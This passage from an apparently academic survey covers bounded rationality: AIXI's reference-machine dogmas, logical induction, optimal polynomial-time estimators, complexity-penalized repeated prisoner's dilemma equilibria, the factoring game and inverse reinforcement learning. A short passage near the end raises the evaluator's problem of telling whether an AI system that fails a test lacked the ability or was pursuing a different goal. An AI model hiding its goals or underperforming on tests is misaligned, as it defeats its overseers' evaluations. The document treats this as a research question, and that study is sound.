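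Leike and Hutter point out, however, that BayesExp must take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful. The standard it meets also compares the agent only with what it can still achieve from its present position, so an agent that has walked into an inescapable trap meets the standard if it does as well as possible inside. Independence from the prior is worth much less if a machine that could break something irreplaceable achieves it this way.

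### Looking for a natural machine

The bad machines look contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that one should consider them unnatural. But it is hard to define "natural" without first choosing a machine. Requiring a short interpreter on some reference machine only moves the choice to the reference machine. The slot-machine example also shows that short interpreters in both directions don't rule out a damaging dogma.

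In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to work out which universal computers are natural by considering all of them together. An unnatural computer can be made from a natural one by having it print one fixed string whenever its input begins with 0, and otherwise run the natural computer on the rest of the input. This computer is still universal, but it gives the fixed string a probability of at least one half, even if the string is a record of a million coin flips. Müller proposed that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so if universal computers emulated one another at random, the process might spend most of its time on the natural ones.

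This works when there are only two machines. Suppose a random input makes the natural computer imitate the bad one with probability 1/1,024, and makes the bad one imitate the natural one with probability 1/2. In the long run, the process spends 512/513 of its time, or about 99.8%, on the natural computer. Averaging probabilities over machines with these weights would greatly reduce the bad one's influence.

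However, Müller proved in 2010 that no stable long-run distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. According to the abstract reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), restricting the process to some subclass of computers may remove part of the dependence in some situations. The theorist then has to justify the choice of subclass.

Another way to average is to put a prior over the machines themselves and update it on data, as a predictor studied in Young's *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) does. If the prior over machines gives the true source of a dataset a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, the predictor loses at most 20 bits of accuracy in total compared with one given the source. Over 1,000 sequences, that is an average of at most 0.02 bits per sequence. But Young also proves that the mixtures formed this way are exactly the priors that single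 universal machines define. They include every dogmatic prior that comes from a universal machine, so averaging removes none of these, and the theorist now has to choose the weights on machines. Young suggests that any class of machines especially suited to induction must therefore restrict these weights.

Most other recent replies defend prediction and do not address action. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) notes that the choice of machine is usually irrelevant, because most inequalities in the field hold only up to a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts only those predictions of its theory that hold on every universal machine. This is a sound rule for a theory of prediction, but if applied to AIXI, it would leave almost no advice about how to act. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026)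 proposes that everyone agree on one simple machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. People could still use their favourite languages through interpreters, as long as the interpreters' lengths were counted openly. This would make researchers' results comparable and prevent anyone from picking a machine to suit a conclusion, but it gives no reason to think that an agent built on the agreed machine would act well.

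### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

A theorist can require an agent to do at least as well as every rival in some class, instead of choosing a prior. Scott Garrabrant and co-authors did this in 2016 with logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They treat the reasoner's probability for a statement as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader is any polynomial-time method for buying and selling shares. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make its possible gains grow without limit while keeping its possible losses bounded.

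Suppose a reasoner considers remote digits of π one after another and always gives probability 0.2 to the digit being a 7. A trader can then sell it, for 20 cents each, shares that pay $1 if the digit is a 7. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader gains an average of 10 cents per share, and its total gain grows without limit. The reasoner must therefore lower its probabilities towards 0.1, unless it finds an efficient way to predict the digits. Under this standard, an agent facing Savage's bet does not have to be certain of every digit.

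But the criterion doesn't constrain the price of any particular bet. Changing the prices on the first million days to arbitrary values gives any trader only a finite extra profit, so prices that met the criterion before the change still meet it afterwards. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also points out that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation the reasoner will need for a given task.

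### Rivals that make promises

Logical induction concerns beliefs. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and each time it picks an option and estimates its reward. Each rival, which they call a hypothesis, recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a rival whenever the rival promises more than the agent's own estimate. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions:

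- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If it rejects a rival infinitely often, it must have tested that rival's advice, and the total reward from the tests must have fallen further and further below the total promised.

Suppose each decision is between a sure payment of *x*, which varies from round to round, and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π. One rival recommends the sure payment and promises *x*. Its promise is always met, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. Another rival recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the digits can't be predicted efficiently, this rival will also pass the agent's tests. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least as high as both promises, and because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average. This requires taking the sure payment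 when *x* is above 1/2 and the digit when *x* is below 1/2, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

Such an agent can't belong to its own class of rivals. If it did, another rival could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward of 1. The agent would never follow this advice, so it would have no failed tests to justify rejecting it. However, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent needs only slightly more time than its rivals. If the rivals run in time proportional to *g*(*t*), the agent can run in time proportional to *g*(*t*) × *q*(*t*), where *q* grows without limit but can grow arbitrarily slowly.

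Their method is an auction. Every rival bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid, decides what the agent does and collects the reward. Each rival gets a small allowance in every round, so even a rival that has lost all its wealth can eventually bid again. One allowance they suggest gives the *i*th rival on the list 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*.

The order of that list matters a great deal at any finite time. Suppose the first rival bids 0.4 in every round and recommends an option whose reward is always 0.4. Another rival can recommend an option whose reward is always 0.8, but it starts with nothing and must save more than 0.4 before it can win. The table shows how long this takes if no other rival bids more than 0.4.

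| Position of the better rival | Rounds before it can win |
| --- | --- |
| 2nd | 3 |
| 3rd | 21 |
| 5th | About 12,400 |
| 10th | About 10<sup>17</sup> |

Once the better rival wins, it makes a profit and keeps winning, so the agent's long-run average is 0.8 wherever the rival stands on the list. The order of the list therefore has much the same role as AIXI's reference machine. It doesn't affect the guarantee in the limit, but it can determine everything the agent does in its lifetime. Unlike a dogmatic AIXI, which never tests the better option, this agent is certain to test it eventually.

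The class of rivals is also a modelling choice. Oesterheld and colleagues usually define it by a specific time limit such as *g*(*t*). Unlike polynomial time, such a limit depends on the type of computer, though they note that their results extend to other complexity classes. The criterion doesn't always determine behaviour, even in the limit. When two of these agents play a game against each other, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee alone, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

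Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave sensibly only in the limit and "need not bet 50-50 'out-of-the-box'" on digits of π. They argue that no theory could specify the best way to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. Bounded optimality does define a best program for such a case, but the designer still has to find it, which is generally hard. Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion comes with a method for building the agent, but with no useful limit on how long the agent will take to perform well.

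### The best estimate in polynomial time

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives a criterion that comes closer to fixing a single answer. Someone offers you a bet on whether 7,614,829 is prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you can see that it is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5. Given these facts and how rare primes of that size are, you put the probability at a little under a quarter. Kosoy asks what makes such a probability correct when the number itself already determines the answer (it is 271 × 28,099, so it is not prime).

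Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the answer for input *x* is yes and 0 if it is no, and suppose inputs of size *k* come from a known distribution. A polynomial-time method *P* is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time rival *Q*,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big]\le \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k)$$

where ε(*k*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *k*. The squared error penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence. If a problem is hard enough that no fast method does noticeably better than guessing, the constant answer 1/2 can be an optimal estimator.

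Optimal estimators are unique up to an equivalence, which one can see by averaging two of them. If *P* and *P*′ are both optimal, their average also runs in polynomial time, and its error is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P-f)^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P'-f)^2\big]-\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P-P')^2\big]$$

The last term is the amount the average gains when *P* and *P*′ disagree. Since the average can't beat either of them by more than ε(*k*), the mean squared difference between *P* and *P*′ is at most 4ε(*k*). Two researchers who find different optimal estimators will therefore give almost the same probabilities on nearly all large inputs. The probabilities are invariant up to a stated error, and neither researcher has to specify a machine, because polynomial time is the same on every ordinary computer.

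They have to agree on the distribution of inputs. The same number can call for different probabilities depending on whether it comes from a licence plate or was chosen by a cryptographer. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so an estimator could answer 1/2 for every number with fewer than a million digits and still be optimal, and so could one that gives much better answers for those numbers.

An optimal estimator may not exist, and one that does may be hard to identify, because proving it optimal means proving that no fast method does better. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist for every problem if they may use short advice for each input size, and if "negligible" covers any improvement that polynomially more resources could bring. The advice is the best short program for that size. Under the same standard, optimal estimators without advice exist when someone can quickly generate typical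 problems together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator tries every sufficiently short program on these examples and uses the one with the smallest error.

### A prior that an agent could use

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy objects to both of the usual ways of making AIXI practical to run on real computers, one of which is to put a time limit or a speed penalty on the programs in Solomonoff's prior. The resulting agent is usually computable but still intractable. Kosoy suspects that such limits fail because they have nothing to do with how a language builds complicated hypotheses out of simple ones. A world of 100 objects with ten possible states each has a short description but 10<sup>100</sup> states, and standard planning methods take time that grows with the number of states. A useful language would have to let the planner exploit the world's division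 into separate objects.

The other way is to accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit, as logical induction does. Kosoy objects that its guarantees lack useful rates of convergence. The reasoner also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems instead of choosing which computations to run, which Kosoy considers "astronomically inefficient". The guarantees are also about beliefs, while a theory of agents needs guarantees about how well agents achieve their goals.

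Kosoy's alternative is a "frugal universal prior" that meets four requirements. It should give simpler hypotheses more weight and be rich enough to describe the real world. An agent should be able to find a nearly optimal plan for each hypothesis efficiently, for example in time polynomial in the lengths of the agent's history and the hypothesis's description. If no action is irreversible, an efficient learning method should also have a bound on its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start.

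The regret bound does the most to answer Leike and Hutter. An agent that meets it can't stay with a bad dogma forever, whatever language expresses its prior, and the bound limits how much reward the agent can lose to the dogma by any given time. But that loss can be large even in a simple environment. Kosoy describes one that gives a reward only after the agent enters a password of *n* bits. Its description is only about *n* bits long, but finding the password takes around 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. A realistic bound must allow for such cases.

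The bound also doesn't cover irreversible actions, which Kosoy calls traps. If one action leads to permanent reward and another to permanent loss, and the agent can't tell which is which, no method does well in both worlds. With traps, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard for a small number of simple hypotheses. The hell in the dogmatic prior is a trap, so the proposal deals with that prior mainly by excluding the kind of environment the prior relies on. This is a serious restriction for an agent in the real world, where some actions, such as stepping off a cliff, can't be undone. Kosoy proposes separate research on traps, including agents that run programs to learn about their own reasoning before they act.

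Kosoy lists several candidate languages. In the most concrete one, a hypothesis combines parts that don't interact and processes that run on different timescales. An agent can then compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. Kosoy doesn't yet have a regret bound for this language and wants to add more operations to it. Another candidate describes environments with diagrams from category theory, and a third uses a logic that allows for imprecise probabilities. Because there are several candidates, the language remains a modelling choice. A regret bound for each would at least show how much that choice can worsen an agent's performance.

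Kosoy also finds it plausible that deep learning already uses something like a frugal universal prior. The forum post *Proof idea* outlines how one might prove a related claim, that Bayesian learning on transformers amounts to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited resources. The post is weak support because it is, by its own description, an early-stage sketch.

Nobody has yet produced a prior that meets all four requirements. As of May 2026, the newest entries in Kosoy's list of posts announce two 2025 papers on learning with imprecise or ambiguous predictions, which are related to the prior but don't provide it. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request by Kosoy, describes a research group made up of Kosoy and Alex Appel, with languages that exploit the world's structure still one of its main areas of work. The request was for a third researcher's salary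 and raised no money.

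## How counting complexity changes the outcome of games between programs

Games are hard for any theory of bounded rationality because each player's best program depends on the other's. A small change in how the theorist counts complexity can therefore change what both players do. Economists have analysed the repeated prisoner's dilemma under at least six ways of counting, so one can compare the counting methods within the same game.

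### The game and its players

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what a player earns in one round.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play only one round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other).

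Many more outcomes are possible if they play forever and care about their average earnings. Each player can threaten to defect forever if the other breaks an agreed pattern, which would hold the other to an average of 1. Any repeating pattern that gives both players at least 1 on average is therefore an equilibrium outcome, a result known as the folk theorem. For example, both players could always cooperate, or one could always cooperate while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, which would give them averages of 1.5 and 4.

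Economists represent limited memory by modelling each player as a finite automaton. Each state of the automaton specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. *Grim trigger* and *tit for tat* each have two states. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Tit for tat copies the other player's last move. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) describes such an automaton as a model of the player's mental process, not as a device the player uses.

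### Limits on the number of states

If the game lasts exactly 100 rounds, unlimited players defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect then. Cooperating in round 99 can't earn any reward in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round.

A limit on memory can prevent this. Suppose both players use grim trigger and neither may have more than 99 states. A player who wants to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last needs a different state for every round, or 100 in total, because a machine that returned to an earlier state would repeat itself and never reach the defection. A player with 99 states could first defect in round 99, but it would gain 2 in that round and lose 2 in the next. Defecting earlier loses more. Cooperation throughout is therefore an equilibrium for any limit from 2 to 99 states.

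Cooperation can survive much higher limits in long games. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman restates a theorem he published in 1985. Suppose both players' limits lie between the tenth root and the tenth power of the number of rounds. If the game is long enough, some equilibrium gives both players an average payoff within 0.1 of what they would earn by always cooperating. Any larger number can replace ten, with a correspondingly smaller gap, if the game is longer still. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that it is enough for the smaller of the two limits to grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

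When the limits exceed the number of rounds, the equilibrium strategies have to fill up the players' memory. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, explain that the strategies do this by forcing each player to remember a stretch of random moves, which takes many states. Halpern and Pass doubt that people cooperate for this reason, since the strategies are complicated and need large automata.

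The effect disappears if both limits are exponential in the length of the game. With 2<sup>100</sup> − 1 states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, a player can have a separate state for every sequence of moves the other might have made before each of the 100 rounds. The equilibria are then the same as for unlimited players. The exact limit therefore matters little over a very wide range, provided that using more states within the limit doesn't lower a player's payoff.

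### States as a tie-breaker

Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) studies the infinitely repeated game and puts no limit on the number of states a machine can have. Its players care first about their average earnings, and prefer fewer states only when two machines earn the same. This preference represents a very small burden of maintaining each state.

Under this rule, grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium strategy. Two players who use it never defect, so either could drop the punishment state and always cooperate, earning the same with one fewer state. Tit for tat fails in the same way. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused states to the decay of institutions and human abilities that nobody uses.

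A punishment survives only if the players use it. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) describes a "password machine" that uses its punishment as part of normal play. One version defects for two rounds and then cooperates, returning to the start whenever the other player departs from the same sequence. Two copies playing each other defect twice and then cooperate forever, so each uses all three of its states. The two rounds of defection don't affect the long-run average payoff.

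Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein showed in 1988 that an opening punishment can support lasting cooperation in a Nash equilibrium. In 1986, Rubinstein had ruled out such cooperation by using a stricter condition, semi-perfect equilibrium, which also requires that neither player want to change machines in any later round. A password machine fails this condition because its player no longer needs the two defecting states after round two. The only outcomes left are mutual defection and patterns in which the players take turns exploiting each other, where every state stays in use. Whether cooperation is possible therefore depends on when players can replace their machines, even if states are counted the same way.

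Neither condition allows the lopsided deal. Abreu and Rubinstein proved that once play settles down, each player must change moves exactly when the other does. In the lopsided deal, one player never changes moves and could therefore manage with a single state.

### A price for each state

Muhammad and Joseph replace the tie-breaker with a computation penalty, which they subtract from a machine's average earnings for each state it has. The password machine has three states and averages 3 against a copy of itself. The table compares it with the possible replies at two penalty levels.

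| Reply to the password machine | States | Average earnings | Net at 0.3 per state | Net at 0.4 per state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password machine | 3 | 3 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| Always defect | 1 | 7/3 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Best machine with two states | 2 | 7/3 | 1.73 | 1.53 |

A player who always defects earns 1, 1 and 5 in turn, because the password machine cooperates in every third round and then starts again. A player who always cooperates never gets past the first state and earns nothing. Two states are too few to give the password, since a machine needs two separate states to defect exactly twice and a third to cooperate. No machine of any size averages more than 3. The password machine is therefore an equilibrium strategy as long as

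$$3-3\lambda\ \ge\ \frac73-\lambda$$

where λ is the price per state. This holds up to λ = 1/3.

A longer password makes constant defection less attractive but takes more states. With *N* rounds of defection, the highest price at which the password machine works is

$$\frac{2N-2}{N(N+1)}$$

This is 0 for one round, 1/3 for two or three, and 0.3 for four. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other machine can support lasting cooperation under a higher complexity penalty than the best password machine can.

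Players can keep taking turns exploiting each other even when the penalty per state is higher. Each player uses a two-state machine that cooperates once, then defects until the other player cooperates. If the machines start in opposite states, each player earns 5 and 0 alternately, for an average of 2.5. Switching to constant defection would reduce a player's average to 1, while switching to constant cooperation would reduce it to 1.5. Constant cooperation is therefore the better way to save a state, and a player gains by switching to it once the penalty per state exceeds 1.

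Muhammad and Joseph prove that mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome when the penalty per state is above 2. They conjecture that a penalty above 1 is enough for payoffs such as 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one can check that case by hand. In any equilibrium with a positive penalty, the two machines have the same number of states. Before penalties, the player who does worse averages at most 3 and could earn at least 1 with a single state, so the total penalty for that player's extra states can be at most 2. If the penalty per state is above 1, that player can have only one extra state, so neither machine has more than two states.

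That leaves the two-state machines. One that keeps cooperating even when the other player defects can't be part of an equilibrium, because its owner would earn 0. Among the rest, a second state raises a player's average only against the alternating machine, and the gain, from 1.5 to 2.5, is no more than 1.

These thresholds depend on the payoffs. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator falls from 5 to 4, cooperation and alternation both survive up to a penalty of 1/2. If it falls to 3.5, cooperation survives up to 3/4 and alternation only up to 1/4. So a theorist who knows only that states are penalized can't tell which pattern will disappear first.

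### Monitoring, randomizing and caution

Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, also counted a machine's transitions. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, explains that this measure reflects how closely a player must monitor the other, so it can differ between machines with equally many states. Muhammad and Joseph report that under this measure the players play an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round, which here means they always defect.

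The password machine shows why. In equilibrium, the other player always makes the move it checks for. A machine that defected twice and then cooperated whatever the other player did would earn the same with three states and less monitoring. But the other player could then defect against it forever without punishment.

Some complexity measures that count monitoring rule out cooperation, but *Strategic complexity in repeated extensive games* (Muto, 2014) finds that cooperation can be an equilibrium when the measure counts a strategy's responsiveness within each round as well as its states. In Muto's version of the game, however, one player moves before the other, so the complexity measure alone doesn't explain the different result.

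*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) restores the folk theorem by deducting a small amount from a player's payoff for each state in the player's machine and letting players choose their machines at random. As the deduction per state tends to zero, equilibria come arbitrarily close to every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives both players more than 1, including the lopsided deal.

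In their construction, the players first punish each other, then go through a long fixed sequence of moves, and finally settle into the agreed pattern. To play this pattern, each player reuses randomly chosen states from the long sequence. A player who knew which states the other was reusing could exploit this, but finding out would take so many extra states that even a small penalty for complexity would outweigh the gain. Under Rubinstein's tie-breaker, a player would use any number of extra states for even the smallest gain in payoff.

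The price alone would not have this effect. Muhammad and Joseph prove that if players can't randomize, every equilibrium at a positive price is also an equilibrium under the tie-breaker. Hernández and Solan therefore need randomizing to be free, and they charge only for the states of the machine that a player ends up using. Abreu and Rubinstein had objected that randomizing is itself complex, so players with limits would avoid it. Hernández and Solan reply that an employer who trains salespeople can choose among training programmes in a sophisticated way even if each salesperson then follows a simple routine. This is a good defence when someone else designs the player, as in bounded optimality, but a weaker one when players choose their own machines.

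Chen instead defines a *lean equilibrium*, in which a player drops states only if the result is still a Nash equilibrium in terms of earnings. Grim trigger is a lean equilibrium, because dropping the punishment state would tempt the other player to defect. The lopsided deal is one too if punishment states don't count towards complexity. The player who always cooperates has to keep track of the rounds, or the other player could defect in all of them.

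This caution makes sense if the other player would find out about the change. Dropping an unused punishment doesn't change anyone's moves, so a player could safely do it in secret, but not if the other player can inspect the program.

The table shows the outcomes together, with the assumption about cost behind each.

| Treatment of complexity | Assumption about cost | Lasting cooperation | Lopsided deal |
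| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, endless game | States are free | Yes | Yes |
| Hard limit, long but finite game (Neyman) | States are free up to a limit that is less than exponential in the game's length | Nearly | Nearly |
| Tie-breaker, players choose once (Abreu and Rubinstein) | Any gain in earnings outweighs any number of states | Yes, after an opening punishment | No |
| Tie-breaker, players can change later (Rubinstein) | The same | No | No |
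| Transitions count too (Banks and Sundaram) | Monitoring the other player adds complexity | No | No |
| Price near zero, random choice of machine (Hernández and Solan) | States have a price but randomizing is free | Nearly | Nearly |
| Cautious simplification (Chen) | Punishment states don't count | Yes | Yes |

Rubinstein called his own measure "very naive" in 1986. In the later essay, he answers the charge that models of bounded rationality are arbitrary by saying that all economic models make very special assumptions, including models of full rationality. He regards models as stories that clarify concepts, not as predictions. That is a fair defence of each model on its own. But whether limited players cooperate changes from row to row, so using one of these models to explain actual cooperation requires evidence that its assumption about complexity is true of the players.

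### When a large advantage in size stops mattering

Some conclusions depend much less on how complexity is counted. In matching pennies, a hider chooses heads or tails each round and a guesser tries to name the same side. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. A hider who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average, whatever the guesser does.

Suppose each player chooses a deterministic automaton at random at the start, and the two automata then play each other forever. When the automata are very small, a difference in size is decisive. A hider with one state has to show the same side every time, so a guesser with two states wins every round from the second on.

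If the hider has 1,000 states and the guesser has a million, the hider can toss a coin 1,000 times in advance, store the results and repeat them forever. Starting from any given state, the guesser's machine has only about a 1 in 7 billion chance of guessing at least 600 of the 1,000 tosses correctly. The chance that it does this well from at least one of its million states is therefore at most about 1 in 7,000, so the guesser is very unlikely to gain much from the repetition.

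Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved a general version for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. As both machines grow, the average payoff each player can guarantee approaches that player's value in a single round, even if one machine's size is a fixed power of the other's. According to Neyman, this holds whenever the larger size is less than exponential in the smaller. It fails in matching pennies if the hider has *n* states and the guesser somewhat more than 2<sup>*n*</sup>, because the guesser can then win almost every round in the long run.

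Ben-Porath's result assumes that players face no penalty for using more states, up to the limit, or for choosing a machine at random. Under those assumptions, a theorist can predict the outcome of a zero-sum game between two large machines without knowing their exact sizes.

### Charging for randomness and memory

In what Halpern and Pass call a machine game, each player can choose any program. As in their work with Seeman, the theorist decides which features of a program's computation reduce the player's payoff, and these can include the use of random numbers. One of their examples is rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the usual equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability 1/3.

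A program that always makes the same move now loses 1 from its score, and one that randomizes loses 2. Whatever the other player does, some single move scores at least as much on average as any random mixture before these deductions, and its deduction is smaller. So neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if neither randomizes, at least one of them could do better by switching moves, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. This is true however small the extra deduction for randomizing is.

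The extra penalty for randomizing would also eliminate the equilibrium in matching pennies between automata with equal size limits. A player who knew the other's machine could win every round in the long run using a machine no larger than the other's, so at least one player would always want to switch machines. Ben-Porath's conclusion is robust to the number of states but not to this penalty.

If the complexity penalty for randomizing is only slightly larger than the penalty for a fixed move, the old equilibrium still holds approximately. For example, if the difference is 0.01 and both players still choose each move with probability 1/3, neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching. In general, the most a player can gain by switching is the difference between the two penalties.

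An equilibrium can fail to exist even when there is no direct penalty for randomizing. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation don't count against a program but later steps do, and programs get their random numbers from fair coin tosses. No program can produce probabilities of exactly 1/3 in a fixed number of tosses, because *k* tosses have 2<sup>*k*</sup> equally likely results and 2<sup>*k*</sup> is never divisible by 3. A program can toss twice, assign one move to each of three results, and try again after the fourth, but it may then need more than 10,000 steps. Any program that always stops within that limit is slightly biased, so the exact equilibrium is lost, although an extremely close approximation remains.

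Halpern and Pass prove that a machine game has an equilibrium if players can choose at random among a finite set of deterministic programs and this randomizing doesn't count as added complexity. The theorem also requires that each player has finitely many possible inputs and that the game's probabilities and payoffs are computable. Hernández and Solan also needed randomizing not to count, so whether to count it is one of the most consequential modelling choices in this field.

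The outcome also depends on whether the model counts information as memory or as input. Tit for tat needs two states in Rubinstein's model, because the machine has to store the other player's last move. Halpern and Pass treat that move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and exploiting a cooperator earns 5. The best reply to tit for tat is to play tit for tat until the last round and then defect. This gains 2 but requires the player to keep track of the round number.

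Suppose that earnings in round *m* count for δ<sup>*m*</sup> of their face value, where δ is between 0.5 and 1, and that any use of memory costs a fixed amount. Tit for tat is then an equilibrium strategy in a game of *N* rounds, where *N* is more than 2, if this amount is at least

$$2\delta^{N}$$

With δ = 0.95, a charge of about 0.012 is enough in a 100-round game, but a 10-round game needs a charge of about 1.2. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation by showing people a counter of the rounds left. If the counter changes how they play, remembering the round was probably a burden.

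### The factoring game

In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) reduce a player's payoff by a fixed proportion for each step of computation. They then let this proportion approach zero, to represent faster and faster computers. In a *uniform equilibrium*, no player could gain in the limit by switching to another fixed program.

Under these rules, rock-paper-scissors keeps its equilibrium once 1 is added to every payoff, because the theory requires nonnegative payoffs. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that every Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game remains an equilibrium, with the same payoffs, in the limit as computers get faster. They add no separate penalty for choosing a program at random, and the effect of any finite delay disappears in that limit.

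Discounting payoffs for the time players take can even create an equilibrium. In one game, each player names a whole number, and whoever names the larger number wins 100. In ordinary game theory this game has no equilibrium, because a player can always name a larger number. Discounting creates one, in which both players spend so long writing down enormous numbers that their payoffs fall to zero.

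The main example is the factoring game. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. Otherwise, Alice wins. The winner gets a payoff of 2 and the loser gets 1. In ordinary game theory Bob always wins, because the theory ignores how hard the calculation is. In practice, one would expect Alice to win by sending a number too large for Bob to factor.

Suppose each step reduces Alice's payoff by 1 part in 1,000 and Bob's by 1 part in a million. In Fortnow and Santhanam's construction, Alice then sends a random number of about 100 binary digits, which she can write down with little loss. Bob gets 1 if he gives up at once. If he factors the number, he gets 2, reduced for each step he takes. Factoring gives him more than giving up only if it takes fewer than about 693,000 steps, because by then the payoff of 2 has halved.

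If Alice's rate falls to 1 part in 10,000 and Bob's to 1 part in 100 million, her number grows to about 750 digits and his time to about 69 million steps. Bob's time therefore grows roughly as the square of her number's length. More generally, if Bob's rate is Alice's rate raised to the power *c*, his time grows roughly as that length raised to the power *c*.

This connects the game to the difficulty of factoring. Let *n* be the length of Alice's number.

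- If *c* is above 1 and some method factors almost all numbers in less than about *n<sup>c</sup>* steps, whatever quick method Alice uses to generate them, Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium.
- If every method that runs in about *n<sup>c</sup>* steps fails on almost all long numbers from some source that Alice can use quickly, there is a uniform equilibrium in which Alice wins.

The exponent *c* therefore determines what counts as fast enough. If both players have the same rate, Alice has a winning equilibrium unless Bob can factor in little more time than it takes to read the number. If *c* can be any fixed number, the outcome depends on whether factoring takes polynomial time on average, which most cryptographers doubt for ordinary computers. It also depends on the kind of computer, since Bob could use Shor's algorithm on a quantum one.

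Other details of the model affect the results less. The results hold for other positive payoffs as long as factoring the number helps Bob and hurts Alice. Fortnow and Santhanam also report that their main results hold under hyperbolic discounting, an alternative that some economists think describes people better.

Even when factoring is hard, there is another uniform equilibrium in which Alice sends the number 2 and Bob wins. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice can avoid it because she moves first, but they leave a formal version of this argument for later work.

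The size of Bob's program matters more. In a uniform equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to a fixed program, which stays the same as computers get faster. Fortnow and Santhanam also define a strong uniform equilibrium, in which neither player can gain even by switching to a different program for each discount rate. If Bob's discount rate becomes negligible compared with Alice's, he wins in every strong uniform equilibrium, however hard factoring is. He can use a program that already contains a table of every number Alice might send, with its factors, and look up the answer quickly.

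The table grows exponentially as the discount rates fall, so nobody could build it for long numbers. Counting running time but not program size therefore gives Bob an advantage he couldn't have in practice. Fortnow and Santhanam suggest letting players switch only to programs of polynomial size. Alice then has a winning equilibrium again, provided that polynomial-size circuits can't factor a fixed share of long numbers. This assumption is stronger than the earlier one, because a circuit can have useful information about numbers of each length built in.

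## Inferring the goals of a bounded agent

A chess player who misses a winning move may not have seen it, or may not want to win. A helper should point out such moves only in the first case. Alignment researchers face the same ambiguity in two forms. An AI system that learns what people want has to learn it from imperfect choices, and an evaluator whose test an AI system fails has to work out whether the system lacked the ability or was pursuing a different goal. Both need a model of how a limited agent turns goals into actions.

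The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. An observer starts with a policy, meaning what the agent does in each situation, and looks for a reward function that would have produced it. This requires a behavioural model, a rule for turning reward functions into policies. The simplest model assumes the agent always acts optimally, which implies that a player who misses a winning move did not want to win. Most researchers therefore use models that allow for mistakes.

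### One choice frequency, many explanations

The most common behavioural model is noisy choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. It uses the exponential rule derived earlier for an agent that pays for information, with a precision β in place of 1/λ. For two options,

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(U(A)-U(B))}}$$

If someone picks A over B 73.1% of the time, the formula implies that the precision times the utility gap equals 1. A precision of 1 with a gap of 1 fits, and so does a precision of 2 with a gap of 0.5. If negative precision is possible, a precision of −1 with a gap of −1 also fits, which would describe someone who prefers B but tends to pick the worse option.

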